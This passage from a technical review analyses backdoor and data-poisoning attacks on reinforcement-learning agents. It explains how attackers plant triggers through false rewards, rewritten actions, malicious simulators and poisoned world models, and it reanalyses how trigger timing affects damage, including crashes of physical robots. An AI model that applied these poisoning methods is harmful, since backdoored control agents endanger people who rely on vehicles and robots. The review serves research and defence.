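| Breakout | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.3% | 84.4% |
| Q*bert | 100% | 100% | 98.4% | 100% | 47.2% | 100% |

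The poisoning budget was 0.5% in the two driving tasks and robot navigation, 0.03% in the Atari games and 0.005% in trading. TrojDRL exceeded 90% success on Highway Merge only with a budget of 2.5%, which reduced the agent's benign return by 11%. SleeperNets exceeded 95% success with a budget of 0.25%.

The comparison favours SleeperNets somewhat, because Rathbun and colleagues report the best of at least six settings for it and the best of two for each rival. Varying the weight within SleeperNets is a cleaner test of the idea. In Car Racing, with the larger value of c, success was 22.3% when the weight was 0 and 100% when it was 1. In Breakout, it was 100% at both weights.

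Fixed rewards did well in the Atari games and in trading but worst on Highway Merge. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that this is because merging to the right at the wrong moment can easily cause a collision, whereas a trader can correct one bad trade the next day. If they are right, a fixed reward is least reliable where a single triggered timestep would do the most damage.

### Changing the recorded action

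When future rewards are weighted heavily, SleeperNets has to use very large false rewards, which a developer who checks for outliers may notice. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an attack that avoids this by keeping every reward within the environment's natural range and changing the agent's recorded actions. The attacker looks for timesteps where the agent's action led to a high return, adds the trigger to the observation, and replaces the recorded action with the target action.

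At the junction, the agent goes instead of stopping and earns 9 points. The altered record shows that it stopped with the trigger present and received 9 points. From this record, the agent learns that stopping when the trigger is present brings a high reward.

The attacker must be able to rewrite stored training data and must know which actions lead to high returns. Q-Incept, the practical version of the attack, learns its own estimate of Q to identify these actions, and alters rewards as well as actions. In later tests by Rathbun and colleagues on four Atari games, it succeeded at least 99.2% of the time. Benign return was close to or above that of untampered agents in three games. In Pacman it was 457, compared with 629 for untampered agents, but their scores had a standard deviation of 237, so the difference may be due to chance.

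### Continuous actions

A weak attacker can reward the target action only when the agent happens to choose it. This happens often if the agent chooses from four joystick moves, but almost never if it sets three torques, because all three would have to match the attacker's values exactly. *UNIDOOR* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by writing the target action into the stored data, as the inception attack does, and pairing it with a false reward.

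They argue that an attacker can't choose the size of the false reward in advance. When they tried TrojDRL with different reward sizes on 38 backdoor tasks, built from six standard control tasks, no single size worked for all of them. UNIDOOR therefore adjusts the reward during training. It keeps a running average of the agent's episode returns:

new average = β × old average + (1 − β) × latest return

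Here β is a smoothing factor between 0 and 1, not the poisoning rate. UNIDOOR rescales this average, compares it with the current attack success rate, and adjusts the false reward. The adjustment is based on the assumption that a larger false reward raises attack success and lowers normal performance. UNIDOOR makes few adjustments because frequent changes can make training unstable. It also doesn't interfere with the agent at first, so that the agent doesn't learn the backdoor, which is easier, at the expense of the task.

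The attacker needs to alter observations and to read and rewrite the agent's stored experience. Ma and colleagues consider these requirements less demanding than those of earlier attacks because the attacker doesn't need to know the training algorithm or network. In Li and colleagues' comparison, UNIDOOR did well on Half-Cheetah but less well on Hopper.

Results for continuous actions depend heavily on who adapted the attack. In the same comparison, TrojDRL succeeded 99% of the time on Hopper. Rathbun and colleagues made their own continuous version of TrojDRL, which scales the false reward to the distance between the chosen action and the target. It succeeded 25.6% of the time on Hopper, and their continuous version of SleeperNets succeeded 7.5% of the time. They suggest that reward-based attacks may need a better adaptation.

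### A simulator that punishes disobedience

Many physics simulators only receive actions and return observations, while the user's own code computes the rewards. A malicious developer of such a simulator therefore can't falsify the rewards and may not know them. Daze, a simulator attack by Rathbun and colleagues, works within these limits by controlling what happens after the agent acts.

Occasionally, the simulator adds the trigger to an observation. If the agent responds with the target action, the simulator does not carry it out. It returns the same observation without the trigger and lets the agent choose again. If the agent responds with anything else, the simulator ignores its choices for a while and carries out random actions instead. For robots, the length of this punishment is

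random timesteps = 8 × distance from the target action, rounded up

where the distance is the largest error at any joint. If the target torque is −1 and the agent chooses 0.5, the error is 1.5 and the agent loses control for 12 timesteps. Random actions usually earn less than the agent's own, so the agent learns to take the target action to keep control. The method needs no knowledge of the task, only that acting at random is a bad way to do it.

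During training, the agent chooses the target action without penalty when the trigger is present, because the simulator never executes it. The action has consequences only after deployment.

The simulator showed the trigger at 1% of timesteps on robot tasks and 0.3% on Atari games. On Hopper, only another 0.3% of timesteps were random. The backdoored agents' benign return was 1,628 on Half-Cheetah, compared with 1,736 for untampered agents, and 2,322 on Hopper, compared with 2,085. The success rates on the robot tasks are among the highest for continuous actions, although the attacker has less access than in earlier attacks.

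Rathbun and colleagues also transferred backdoored policies to physical robots. A wheeled robot drove straight into the intersection when the trigger was present. In a second task, a robot with an arm had to carry a ball to a table. During simulated training, its policy took the target action 93.2% of the time and had a benign return of 393, against 441 for an untampered agent. With the trigger present, the physical robot turned sharply, crashed and dropped the ball. These demonstrations show a backdoor can survive the move from simulator to hardware, but they don't give a failure rate over many runs.

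In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun and colleagues argued that an attacker needs no more access to alter finished episodes than to alter each timestep as it happens. But in the simulator paper, they describe altering finished episodes as more invasive, since it may require malware that can reach the memory of the victim's computer.

### Compromised components and finished agents

*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2026) shows that a backdoor can return after retraining, which developers often try when they don't trust an agent. The paper's TrojanentRL attack hides the backdoor in a component of the training system, so an agent retrained from scratch with that component acquires the backdoor again. The attacker has to compromise the component but doesn't need to control the whole training process.

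Their other attack, InfrectroRL, adds a backdoor to a trained agent without using any training, validation or test data. The attacker can't falsify rewards once training is over, so they have to change the network itself. According to Vyas and colleagues, both attacks perform about as well as the leading training-time attacks in six Atari games.

Attackers can also train the agent by imitation. In BackdooRL, the attacker controls the whole training process and trains the agent to copy a second policy when it observes the trigger. Gong and colleagues' attack also takes its bad behaviour from a second agent, but delivers it through a poisoned dataset.

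### Agents that plan with a learned model

Some agents learn a world model, a network that predicts the outcome and reward of a given action. Because world models are expensive to train, developers may download one. In *TrojanWorld*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) study an attacker who trains and publishes a world model. The attacker controls all of the model's training, including the data, but does not change the part of the agent that chooses actions.

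The trigger is a magenta sphere that appears in the scene without touching anything. For an agent whose policy acts on the world model's internal summary of the situation, z, training reduces the difference between the chosen action and the target:

loss = ‖policy(z) − target action‖² / number of action components

The policy stays fixed, so training can reduce the loss only by changing z. The world model learns to represent a scene containing the sphere in a way that makes the policy take the target action.

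Other agents use the world model to score possible plans and carry out the first action of a good one. For these, the loss compares a plan that starts with the target action with a rival plan that differs only in its first action:

loss = max(0, margin + rival's score − target's score)

The loss is 3 when the margin is 1, a rival plan scores 5 and the target plan scores 3. It falls to 0 when the target plan leads the rival by at least 1. Huang and colleagues average this loss over the strongest rivals.

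Two further losses keep the agent's behaviour unchanged in scenes without the sphere and train the agent to continue the target action for several timesteps after the sphere disappears.

Unlike most of the work on training methods, TrojanWorld reports the return drop under a short persistent trigger. The sphere appears halfway through the episode and stays for 16% of it. These are average results for two simulated movement tasks, Finger Spin and Walker Walk:

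| Agent | How it acts | Untampered agent's return | Benign return | Return drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Recurrent policy | 817 | 818 | 45.2% |
| R2-Dreamer | Recurrent policy | 809 | 800 | 46.9% |
| TD-MPC2 | Planning from recent observations | 950 | 953 | 17.7% |

The sphere hardly affected untampered agents, which lost at most 1.3% of their return.

If the agent earns reward at a steady rate, about half of its return remains to be earned when the sphere appears. The two recurrent agents lost nearly all of that half, so the damage must have continued well after the sphere disappeared. TD-MPC2 lost a share of its return about equal to the share of the episode in which the sphere was visible. Removing the training loss that prolongs the behaviour had a similar effect on DreamerV3 in Finger Spin, reducing its drop in return from 50.2% to 21.3%.

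Huang and colleagues also varied when the sphere appeared. In Finger Spin, TD-MPC2 lost 17.3% of its return when the sphere appeared at the start of the episode, 17.9% in the middle and 15.2% at the end. It lost 99.8% when the sphere stayed for the whole episode, so the length of exposure mattered far more than onset for this agent and task. Onset had a larger effect on R2-Dreamer in a task where a robot arm opens a drawer. The attack lowered the agent's success rate by 100% when the sphere appeared at the start or in the middle, but by 75% when it appeared at the end.

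Each of these figures comes from only 10 episodes. This matters most in tasks scored by success rate, where one failed episode lowers the rate by 10 percentage points. In two tasks with a simulated hand, even an untampered R2-Dreamer appeared to lose 25% of its successes when the sphere was visible.

Controlling the agent's actions also didn't guarantee damage. In two tasks where TD-MPC2 had to push a button, its actions were very close to the target action while the sphere was visible, yet its success rate fell by only 6.3%. The agent presumably had time to recover and finish the task.

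### Ordinary training techniques that help or hinder the attacker

Neural networks can lose their ability to learn during long training, so developers add techniques to preserve it. In *Angel or Demon*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how seven of these techniques affect backdoors. They combined TrojDRL, BadRL, SleeperNets and UNIDOOR with 47 backdoor tasks, and ran each combination three times with each technique and three times with none. They did this for backdoors planted during the original training and for backdoors added by training a finished agent further. Including tests of several techniques at once, they ran 14,664 cases.

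The techniques had little effect on the attack success rate when the attacker was present from the start, but most of them reduced it when the attacker began with a finished agent. Weight clipping, which limits the size of the network's weights, reduced the rate by 17.5% on average, and spectral normalisation, which limits how strongly a layer responds to changes in its input, reduced it by 11.8%. But weight clipping also reduced normal performance by 20.2%. These techniques barely affect normal performance without a backdoor, so the loss seems to come from the conflict between the backdoor and the task. An attacked agent that performs poorly is easier to reject, which may help a defender as much as the lower success rate.

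Only sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, clearly helped the attacker. Ordinary training looks for weights w that make a loss L small. SAM looks for weights that keep the loss small even after the worst possible small change ε:

minimise over w: the maximum of L(w + ε), for all ε up to a fixed size

In tests on three simulated robots where the attacker started with an already trained agent, SAM raised the attack success rate from 17.8% to 32.6% and normal performance from 74.5% to 81.4%. Combining SAM with other techniques raised these figures to up to 41.8% and 91.5%, even though some of those techniques hinder the attack when used alone.

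Ma and colleagues examined the networks to explain the results. The backdoor seemed to depend on a few unusually large weights, which weight clipping reduces. The backdoor also made the loss very sensitive to small changes in the weights. SAM responds most strongly to this kind of sensitivity, so it may strengthen the training signal from the few triggered examples and help the network learn the backdoor. This explanation fits the measurements, but most of them are correlations between a technique, a property of the network and the outcome.

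Without any of the techniques, the four attacks succeeded only 17.8% of the time on average against robot agents that were already trained. The success rates near 100% in papers that introduce an attack come from settings where the attacker usually has access from the beginning and has tuned the attack to the task.

### How these experiments schedule their triggers

An attack success rate describes single responses, and most of these experiments go no further:

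| Attack | When the trigger is present in the test | Return or score under the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | At almost every timestep | Yes |
| SleeperNets | At every timestep of an episode recorded without it | No |
| Daze | Success averaged over separate observations | Not in the main comparisons |
| TrojanWorld | For one unbroken 16% of the episode, with some tests of other schedules | Yes |

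*Angel or Demon* also evaluates attacks by success rate and normal performance, but not by the return under the trigger. UNIDOOR likewise tracks success step by step during training. Ma and colleagues see an advantage in such backdoors because the attacker can switch them on and off at chosen timesteps and cause different kinds of harm by changing only the schedule.

The test used for SleeperNets is particularly far from a real attack. Rathbun and colleagues let the agent complete a normal episode, add the trigger to the recorded observations, and calculate how likely the agent would have been to take the target action at each one. The agent never carries out those actions, so in Car Racing every recorded observation comes from a car that is driving normally. If the attacker showed the trigger for 20 timesteps in a row, the car might be spinning after the first five, and the test doesn't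 measure whether the agent would then keep turning right.

Training rarely shows the agent a trigger that lasts more than one timestep. SleeperNets chooses its triggered timesteps at random, so at a poisoning rate of 0.5% only about one in 200 triggers has another directly after it. Under Daze, the trigger disappears as soon as the agent has responded. Both methods therefore teach a response to a single-frame trigger. A persistent trigger works only if the agent repeats that response in the unfamiliar situations that its own bad actions create.

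Some agents receive four frames together as one observation. Kiourti and colleagues put the patch in the newest frame only, while Rathbun and colleagues, in SleeperNets, put it in all four. An attacker who draws on the screen would have to keep the SleeperNets trigger there for four consecutive frames before the agent received the observation it was trained on. A shorter trigger might still work, but the published success rates don't cover that case.

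## Single-frame and persistent triggers compared at equal exposure

Gong and colleagues measured how trigger timing affects return using BAFFLE, their attack on offline datasets. They let the agents carry out their bad actions and added up the lost reward, using six trigger schedules, nine training algorithms and four tasks. With about 20 triggered timesteps per episode, a persistent trigger lowered the return more than a series of single-frame triggers in all 36 combinations of algorithm and task. The size of the difference is uncertain, because the persistent trigger probably appeared early in the episode, when there was more return to lose, and a later experiment with the same schedules found almost no difference on average.

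### How BAFFLE poisons a dataset

BAFFLE needs a bad action for every situation in which the trigger might appear. Gong and colleagues get these actions from a second agent, which they train on the same dataset to minimise its return. They don't take the lowest-rewarded actions from the dataset because reasonably good policies usually produce such datasets, so even those actions may do little harm. Nor do they only lower the rewards of good actions, because that would teach the agent to avoid those actions under the trigger without teaching it to choose harmful ones.

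They argue that this works better offline than online. A robot that learned online to minimise its return would soon fall over at the start of every episode, so it would never learn how to fail while running. An offline dataset already contains observations of running robots, so the return-minimising agent can learn a bad action for each observation.

The attacker then picks 10% of the records at random and makes three changes to each:

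- add the trigger to the observation
- replace the action with the return-minimising agent's choice
- set the reward to the 75th percentile of rewards in the clean dataset

A record (s, a, r) becomes (s + δ, a_w, r_h), where δ is the trigger, a_w is the bad action and r_h is the new reward, set at the 75th percentile of the clean rewards. This is high enough to make the bad action attractive, but it doesn't stand out, because a quarter of the clean rewards are higher. The published procedure changes nothing else, so the next observation is still the result of the original action. The training data therefore make the bad action appear to lead to a good state.

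For the simulated robots, the trigger sets three velocity readings to their median values in the dataset. For lane keeping in CARLA, the trigger is a white 4 × 4 pixel patch that covers 0.7% of the camera image, in the top-left corner. The Hopper dataset contains two million records, the Half-Cheetah and Walker2D datasets one million each, and the lane-keeping dataset 100,000. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the attacker alters between 10,000 and 200,000 records.

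The attacker doesn't need to know which algorithm the victim will use. Gong and colleagues tested nine algorithms. Behavioural cloning copies the actions in the dataset and ignores the rewards, including the false ones, so it learns the backdoor purely by imitation. The other eight (AWAC, BCQ, BEAR, CQL, IQL, PLAS-P, SAC-off and TD3+BC) use the rewards in different ways.

Poisoning lowered the average benign return by 9.6% on Hopper, 3.0% on Walker2D, 0.7% in lane keeping and 0.3% on Half-Cheetah. Much of the loss on Hopper came from BEAR, whose results on that task are known to vary widely. Poisoning rates of 20% to 40% tended to reduce normal performance more, so the tests of trigger timing all use 10%.

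### The return under six schedules

In three of the schedules, a single-frame trigger appears at a regular interval of 10, 20 or 50 timesteps. In the other three, a persistent trigger appears once, at a random moment, and lasts 5, 10 or 20 timesteps. Gong and colleagues averaged each agent's return over 100 test episodes per schedule. These are the average drops in normalised return across the nine algorithms:

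| Task | Single frames, interval 10 | Single frames, interval 20 | Single frames, interval 50 | Persistent, length 5 | Persistent, length 10 | Persistent, length 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 45.8% | 39.2% | 28.3% | 44.2% | 47.8% | 63.2% |
| Half-Cheetah | 36.2% | 23.4% | 12.9% | 10.5% | 31.3% | 53.9% |
| Walker2D | 59.9% | 29.9% | 14.9% | 26.0% | 38.2% | 64.7% |
| CARLA lane keeping | 20.1% | 17.2% | 5.2% | 22.4% | 26.0% | 47.4% |

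In the robot tasks, a single-frame trigger shown every 50 timesteps gives the same exposure as a persistent trigger of length 20. The persistent trigger caused a drop in return 2.2 times as large as the single-frame trigger did on Hopper, 4.2 times as large on Half-Cheetah and 4.3 times as large on Walker2D. Lane-keeping episodes last about 200 timesteps, so the matching interval is 10, and the persistent trigger caused a drop 2.4 times as large.

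In all three robot tasks, the persistent trigger of length 20 also did more harm on average than 100 single frames. On Hopper, even a persistent trigger of length 5 did about as much harm as single frames at an interval of 10.

No algorithm resisted the attack. Under the longest trigger, the average drop in return across the four tasks ranged from 44.0% for SAC-off to 65.3% for PLAS-P. SAC-off's smaller drop does not show that it is safer, because it failed to learn Half-Cheetah and lane keeping and did poorly on the other two tasks.

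Some of the published averages don't match the individual results. For Hopper at length 10, the published average drop is 47.8%, but the nine individual drops average 52.1%. The published averages used in the equal-exposure comparison are all within one percentage point of the correct value.

### Half-Cheetah in points

Half-Cheetah is the easiest task to interpret because a fall doesn't end the episode, so every scheduled single-frame trigger appears. These are the average returns of the nine agents, with the loss calculated from them:

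| Schedule | Triggered timesteps | Average return | Loss | Loss per triggered timestep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 0 | 3,847 | – | – |
| Single frames, interval 50 | 20 | 3,384 | 463 | 23 |
| Single frames, interval 20 | 50 | 2,934 | 913 | 18 |
| Single frames, interval 10 | 100 | 2,367 | 1,480 | 15 |
| Persistent, length 5 | 5 | 3,494 | 353 | 71 |
| Persistent, length 10 | 10 | 2,568 | 1,279 | 128 |
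| Persistent, length 20 | 20 | 1,606 | 2,241 | 112 |

Without a trigger, the agents earn about 3.8 points per timestep. A single-frame trigger at an interval of 50 therefore reduces the return by as much as the agents earn in six timesteps of normal running. The persistent trigger of length 20 lasts one second of simulated time and reduces the return by as much as they earn in 580 timesteps, or 29 seconds. Most of this loss must come after the trigger has disappeared.

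A persistent trigger causes the most loss per timestep, on average, from its sixth timestep to its tenth. A trigger of length 5 reduced return by 353 points. Extending it to 10 timesteps reduced return by another 926, and extending it from 10 to 20 by another 962. The pattern is clearer in individual agents. The AWAC agent lost 98 points to a trigger of length 5 but 1,685 to one of length 10, and the TD3+BC agent lost 105 and 797.

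Single-frame triggers show no such jump. Making them five times as frequent roughly tripled the total loss, so the average loss per trigger fell.

One of the nine agents, trained with SAC-off, never learned to run. Excluding it barely changes the ratio between the average losses, which become 518 points for 20 single frames and 2,518 for the persistent trigger. The average percentage losses published for Half-Cheetah also contain an error. The BEAR agent's return fell from 4,100 to 1,773 under the longest trigger, a drop of 52.0%, but the published figure is 78.9%. Recalculating the percentages from the returns and leaving out SAC-off gives an average drop of 10.9% for single frames and 53.0% for the persistent trigger.

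### How many triggers the agents received

If a fall ends the episode on Hopper and Walker2D, as it does by default, agents that fall early receive fewer triggers than planned, so their actual exposure is not equal. The behavioural-cloning agent on Hopper earned 3,544 points without a trigger, or about 3.5 per timestep. With a single-frame trigger every 50 timesteps, it earned 1,497 points, which takes about 420 timesteps at that rate. It probably received eight or nine of the planned 20 triggers before it fell. With a trigger every 10 timesteps, it earned 805 points, which suggests it received about 23 of the planned 100. This may be why more frequent triggers add relatively little damage on Hopper.

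A fall can also cut a persistent trigger short. If the robot falls after ten bad actions, the remaining ten timesteps of a 20-timestep trigger never happen.

This doesn't undermine the ranking of the schedules, since a trigger after the end of the episode couldn't have reduced the return. But it prevents readers from calculating the loss per triggered timestep for Hopper or Walker2D from the published returns. It also limits what the comparison measures, because the return of an agent that has fallen mostly reflects how early it fell.

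In lane keeping, the figure of 20 single-frame triggers is based on the average length of clean agents' episodes, so backdoored agents that crashed early received fewer. The same 20 triggered timesteps make up about 10% of a lane-keeping episode but 2% of a full robot episode.

### When the persistent trigger appeared

Gong and colleagues start the persistent trigger at a random timestep but don't give the range they chose from. Their results suggest that the trigger usually appeared early.

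The trigger of length 20 can't have appeared much later than step 200 on average in the Hopper episodes. The behavioural-cloning agent scored 699 under this trigger, which it would normally earn in about 200 timesteps, and a robot keeps what it has earned before the trigger appears. Three other agents with benign returns near 3,570 scored between 732 and 858, which points to the same conclusion. If the onset were equally likely to fall anywhere in a 1,000-step episode, it would come near the middle on average, and an agent that always fell when the trigger appeared would still keep about half of its return. The behavioural-cloning agent should then have kept about 1,750 of its 3,544 points.

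Early termination can't explain a similar result on Half-Cheetah. If the trigger's onset is evenly distributed over the episode, an agent that acted like the weakest agent from the onset to the end would lose only about 51% of its normalised return. The AWAC agent lost 67%. With 100 test episodes, chance variation in the onset would typically change the 51% figure by about three percentage points, far too little to explain the gap. To lose 67%, the agent would have had to do much worse than the weakest agent for the rest of the episode, even though it returned to its normal policy after 20 timesteps.

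This is an inference from the scores, which readers could check against the code that Gong and colleagues released. If it is right, the comparison varies timing as well as continuity, because the persistent trigger comes early in the episode and the single-frame triggers are spread throughout it. Some single-frame triggers therefore appear when little return is left to lose.

One can put a rough limit on how much this matters. In the extreme case, every persistent trigger started at step 0. Moving the onset to a random point would leave, on average, half the episode for the damage to accumulate, so it would at most halve the drop in return, as long as the robot is equally vulnerable throughout. Halving the drops gives these figures:

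| Task | Single frames, interval 50 | Persistent, length 20, as published | Persistent, length 20, halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 28% | 63% | 32% |
| Half-Cheetah | 13% | 54% | 27% |
| Walker2D | 15% | 65% | 32% |

Even then, the persistent trigger does more harm on average in every robot task. It still causes about twice the damage on Half-Cheetah and Walker2D, but the two triggers do nearly equal damage on Hopper. For individual agents, the single-frame trigger would do more harm in nine of the 27 robot comparisons, five of them on Hopper. The true correction should be smaller, because an agent that scored 699 before falling can't have received every trigger at step 0.

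### What clean agents would have lost

Gong and colleagues showed the triggers to clean agents only as single frames at an interval of 20. The clean agents lost 3.3% of their return on average (4.0% in the robot tasks and 1.3% in lane keeping), compared with 27.4% for the backdoored agents. For that schedule, the backdoor caused most of the backdoored agents' loss.

They report no such test for persistent triggers, where it matters more. A running robot's joint velocities change constantly, and its policy uses them to keep its balance. A single false reading is replaced by a true one at the next timestep, but a trigger that lasts 20 timesteps leaves the policy without true values for three of its velocities throughout. Even a clean Half-Cheetah might stumble if it lost that information for a second. Some of the 53.9% drop may therefore come from lost information, but the published results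 are not enough to estimate how much.

This problem should be smaller in lane keeping, where the patch covers a corner of the image and hides almost nothing that a driver needs. But the lane-keeping evidence is the weakest in another respect, because few of the agents could drive.

### Lane keeping without the agents that couldn't drive

The percentage drops of the five lane-keeping agents that had hardly learned the task say little about a competent driver. These are the results for the other four:

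| Algorithm | Benign return | Single frames, interval 10 | Drop | Persistent, length 20 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 400 | 315 | 15.7% | 207 | 35.5% |
| BCQ | 221 | 160 | 16.8% | 23 | 54.4% |
| CQL | 419 | 290 | 23.0% | 216 | 36.1% |
| IQL | 420 | 386 | 6.1% | 379 | 9.1% |
| Average | 365 | 288 | 15.4% | 206 | 33.8% |

Both schedules look less harmful when agents that had not learned the task are excluded, but the persistent trigger still causes about twice as large a drop in return as single-frame triggers. The IQL agent hardly reacted to either, losing 34 points to single-frame triggers and 41 to the persistent trigger.

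### How much weight 36 out of 36 can bear

All 36 comparisons had results in the same direction, which is unlikely to be luck, but they are not independent. Within each task, all nine agents learned from data with the same trigger and the same source of bad actions. If the trigger happened to work better with one schedule, it would do so for every algorithm.

Several of the margins are also small. On Hopper, the CQL agent scored 1,951 under the persistent trigger and 1,996 under single frames. The SAC-off agent scored 497 under the persistent trigger and 527 under single frames on Hopper, and −325 and −319 respectively on Half-Cheetah. Gong and colleagues give one average return for each agent and schedule, with no measure of spread. Averaging over 100 test episodes reduces the effect of chance during testing, but it doesn't measure how much the results would change if someone trained the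 agents again.

The Hopper results for CQL probably contain a misprint as well. The published benign return is 3,075, but the agent scored higher, 3,321, under a persistent trigger of length 5, and the paper reports this as a 6.4% drop. A benign return of about 3,531 would reproduce all six of the agent's published percentages.

Gong and colleagues added random noise to the observations to test whether an imprecise trigger still works, and the average drop hardly changed, from 31.0% to 30.4%. They describe the schedule as single frames at an interval of 20. But in lane keeping, seven of the nine figures for the drop before adding noise are identical to the earlier results for the persistent trigger of length 20. Either the test used a different schedule in that task or the figures come from the wrong column.

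### A later test of the same schedules

*UBA-ORL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested all six schedules on Hopper and Walker2D with a different attack, which exploits unlearning. Unlearning means removing the influence of particular training data from a trained agent. A developer might have to do this when a contributor withdraws data for privacy reasons, and the surest method is to retrain the agent without that data.

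The attacker contributes two sets of episodes, both with high rewards and the trigger present throughout. One set pairs the trigger with bad actions from a return-minimising agent, as BAFFLE does, and the other pairs it with the original good actions. While the dataset contains both, the agent learns conflicting responses to the trigger, which usually keeps the backdoor weak. The attacker then asks the developer to delete the set with good actions. After retraining, the average drop in return under a persistent trigger of length 10 rose from 10.1% to 33.5%.

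Wang and colleagues express the drop as a percentage of the benign return. The table below gives their results after retraining, beside results recalculated in the same way from the returns that Gong and colleagues published. "Single" means single frames at an interval of 50, and "persistent" means one trigger of length 20:

| Agent | Wang and colleagues: single | Wang and colleagues: persistent | Gong and colleagues: single | Gong and colleagues: persistent |
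|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TD3+BC | 23.6% | 44.5% | 22.4% | 79.5% |
| Hopper, BCQ | 46.9% | 47.8% | 32.4% | 53.4% |
| Hopper, IQL | 38.2% | 44.3% | 11.8% | 76.0% |
| Walker2D, TD3+BC | 1.8% | 30.3% | 0.5% | 73.0% |
| Walker2D, BCQ | 65.1% | 38.7% | 13.9% | 58.9% |
| Walker2D, IQL | 65.4% | 37.8% | 0.2% | 55.6% |
| Average | 40.2% | 40.6% | 13.6% | 66.0% |

In the newer experiment, the persistent trigger did more harm to four of the six agents, and the averages are almost equal.

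Part of the explanation may be when the persistent trigger starts. Wang and colleagues choose its start from the whole nominal length of the episode, so even a trigger that always makes the robot fall should reduce a capable agent's return by only about half. None of their persistent triggers, of any length, caused a drop above 47.8%, while single frames at an interval of 10 caused drops of up to 88.1%. In the older experiment, all six agents lost more than half their return to the persistent trigger. This contrast supports the inference that the trigger started early in the older experiment.

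The Walker2D comparison may further disadvantage the persistent trigger. After retraining, the IQL agent's benign return was only 1,438, so it may often have fallen well before step 1,000 even without a trigger. If it fell before step 700, a persistent trigger due at that step would never have appeared, but a series of single-frame triggers would have started much earlier.

Onset can't explain why single frames did three times as much harm in the newer experiment as in the older one, but the attacks differ in several other ways. Wang and colleagues poison whole episodes and overwrite six velocity readings with unusually high values, whereas BAFFLE overwrites three with medians. Six extreme readings might unbalance a robot within one timestep even without a backdoor. Wang and colleagues report no test of this on clean agents.

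They also ran BAFFLE with a persistent trigger of length 10, and returns dropped by 16.0% on average. The average drop calculated from the original returns for the same six agents is 44.4%. A later onset could halve that to about 22%, so something else must also have weakened the attack. The largest discrepancy is for IQL on Hopper, which lost 80.2% in the original experiment and nothing in the new one. The trigger may be responsible, but the paper describes it inconsistently. For this comparison, the appendix gives the six-reading version and the main text gives the original three readings.

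Both experiments contain irregularities that make any single pair of results hard to trust. For three of the six agents in the newer one, 20 single frames did more harm after retraining than 50 did. The IQL agent on Walker2D, for example, lost 65.4% of its return with 20 frames (an interval of 50) and 32.7% with 50 frames (an interval of 20). In the older experiment, the AWAC agent on Hopper lost 34.3% and 9.0% at the same two intervals.

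Whether a backdoor appears active can also depend on the trigger schedule. Before the deletion request, when the conflicting data should have kept the backdoor weak, the IQL agent on Walker2D lost 12.7% of its return with a persistent trigger of length 10 and 54.5% with single-frame triggers at an interval of 50.

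## Why timing changes the damage, and how the moment is chosen

Gong and colleagues found that consecutive bad actions can do more harm than the same number spread out, but they didn't explain why. Consecutive bad actions may push an agent off course faster than its policy corrects the error, and they may cause a fall or crash from which the agent can't recover. If these hypotheses are right, an agent should also be more vulnerable at some moments than at others. Several attackers have tried to exploit this by choosing when to show the trigger.

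### How errors add up

A toy model makes the first reason concrete. It is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose a robot's deviation from its normal movement starts at 0. Each bad action adds 1, and 90% of the deviation remains at the next timestep because the policy corrects the other 10%:

new deviation = 0.9 × old deviation + (1 if the action is bad, otherwise 0)

After n consecutive bad actions, the deviation is

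1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ = 10 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

Twenty consecutive bad actions produce a deviation of 8.8. If they come 50 timesteps apart, only 0.5% of each action's effect remains when the next one occurs, and the deviation never exceeds about 1.01.

The effect on the return depends on how much reward a given deviation costs. These are the total costs under four different assumptions, if the episode leaves enough time to recover after the last bad action:

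| Cost of a deviation | 20 consecutive bad actions | 20 bad actions, 50 timesteps apart |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the deviation | 200 | 200 |
| Proportional to its square | 1,168 | 106 |
| Proportional up to 1, then constant | 50 | 200 |
| Nothing up to 5, then the episode ends | Fails at the seventh bad action | Never fails |

With proportional losses, every bad action reduces the return by 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 10, so timing makes no difference. With squared losses, consecutive bad actions do about 11 times as much damage as spread-out ones. Squared losses are plausible for a walking robot, which may hardly slow down when it leans a little but stop altogether when it leans a lot. If the loss levels off, spreading the bad actions out does four times as much damage as grouping them, because an agent that has already stopped earning reward may have little left to lose from another bad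 action.

A persistent trigger therefore does more harm in this model only if large deviations reduce the return disproportionately more than small ones (a convex loss), or if a large deviation causes a failure that the agent can't undo.

Half-Cheetah allows a rough check of the convex explanation because a fall doesn't end the episode. When Gong and colleagues doubled the trigger length from 5 to 10, the average loss rose by a factor of 3.6. Doubling it again to 20 raised the loss by a factor of 1.8. The toy model with squared penalties gives factors of 3.4 and 3.0. A penalty that rises steeply at first and then levels off would fit the measurements better.

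The speed of recovery matters too. This table repeats the calculation for policies that correct errors faster or slower:

| Deviation remaining after one timestep | Peak, consecutive | Peak, 50 timesteps apart | Squared cost, consecutive ÷ spaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| 90% | 8.8 | 1.01 | 11.0 |
| 99% | 18.2 | 2.5 | 5.1 |

A policy that corrects every error immediately is equally safe under both schedules. If it recovers very slowly, even spaced bad actions add up. The difference in damage is largest when recovery takes many timesteps but still finishes before the next single-frame trigger. An interval of 50 timesteps gives Hopper 0.4 seconds to recover and Half-Cheetah 2.5 seconds, so the same interval may be short for one robot and long for another.

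Another assumption of the model is that all the bad actions push in the same direction. If the pushes go in random directions, they partly cancel. Twenty consecutive random pushes typically leave a deviation of about 2.3 instead of 8.8, and with squared costs both schedules have the same expected cost. A backdoor that makes the agent act at random, like the untargeted version of TrojDRL, should therefore gain less from a persistent trigger than one that steers the agent consistently towards failure. Gong and colleagues used the second kind and didn't compare the two.

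Real policies probably recover less well than the policy in the model, which corrects 10% of any deviation, however large. A trained agent has usually had little practice at recovering from large deviations, and an offline agent may have had none if its dataset comes from robots that rarely stumbled.

### Failures that end the episode

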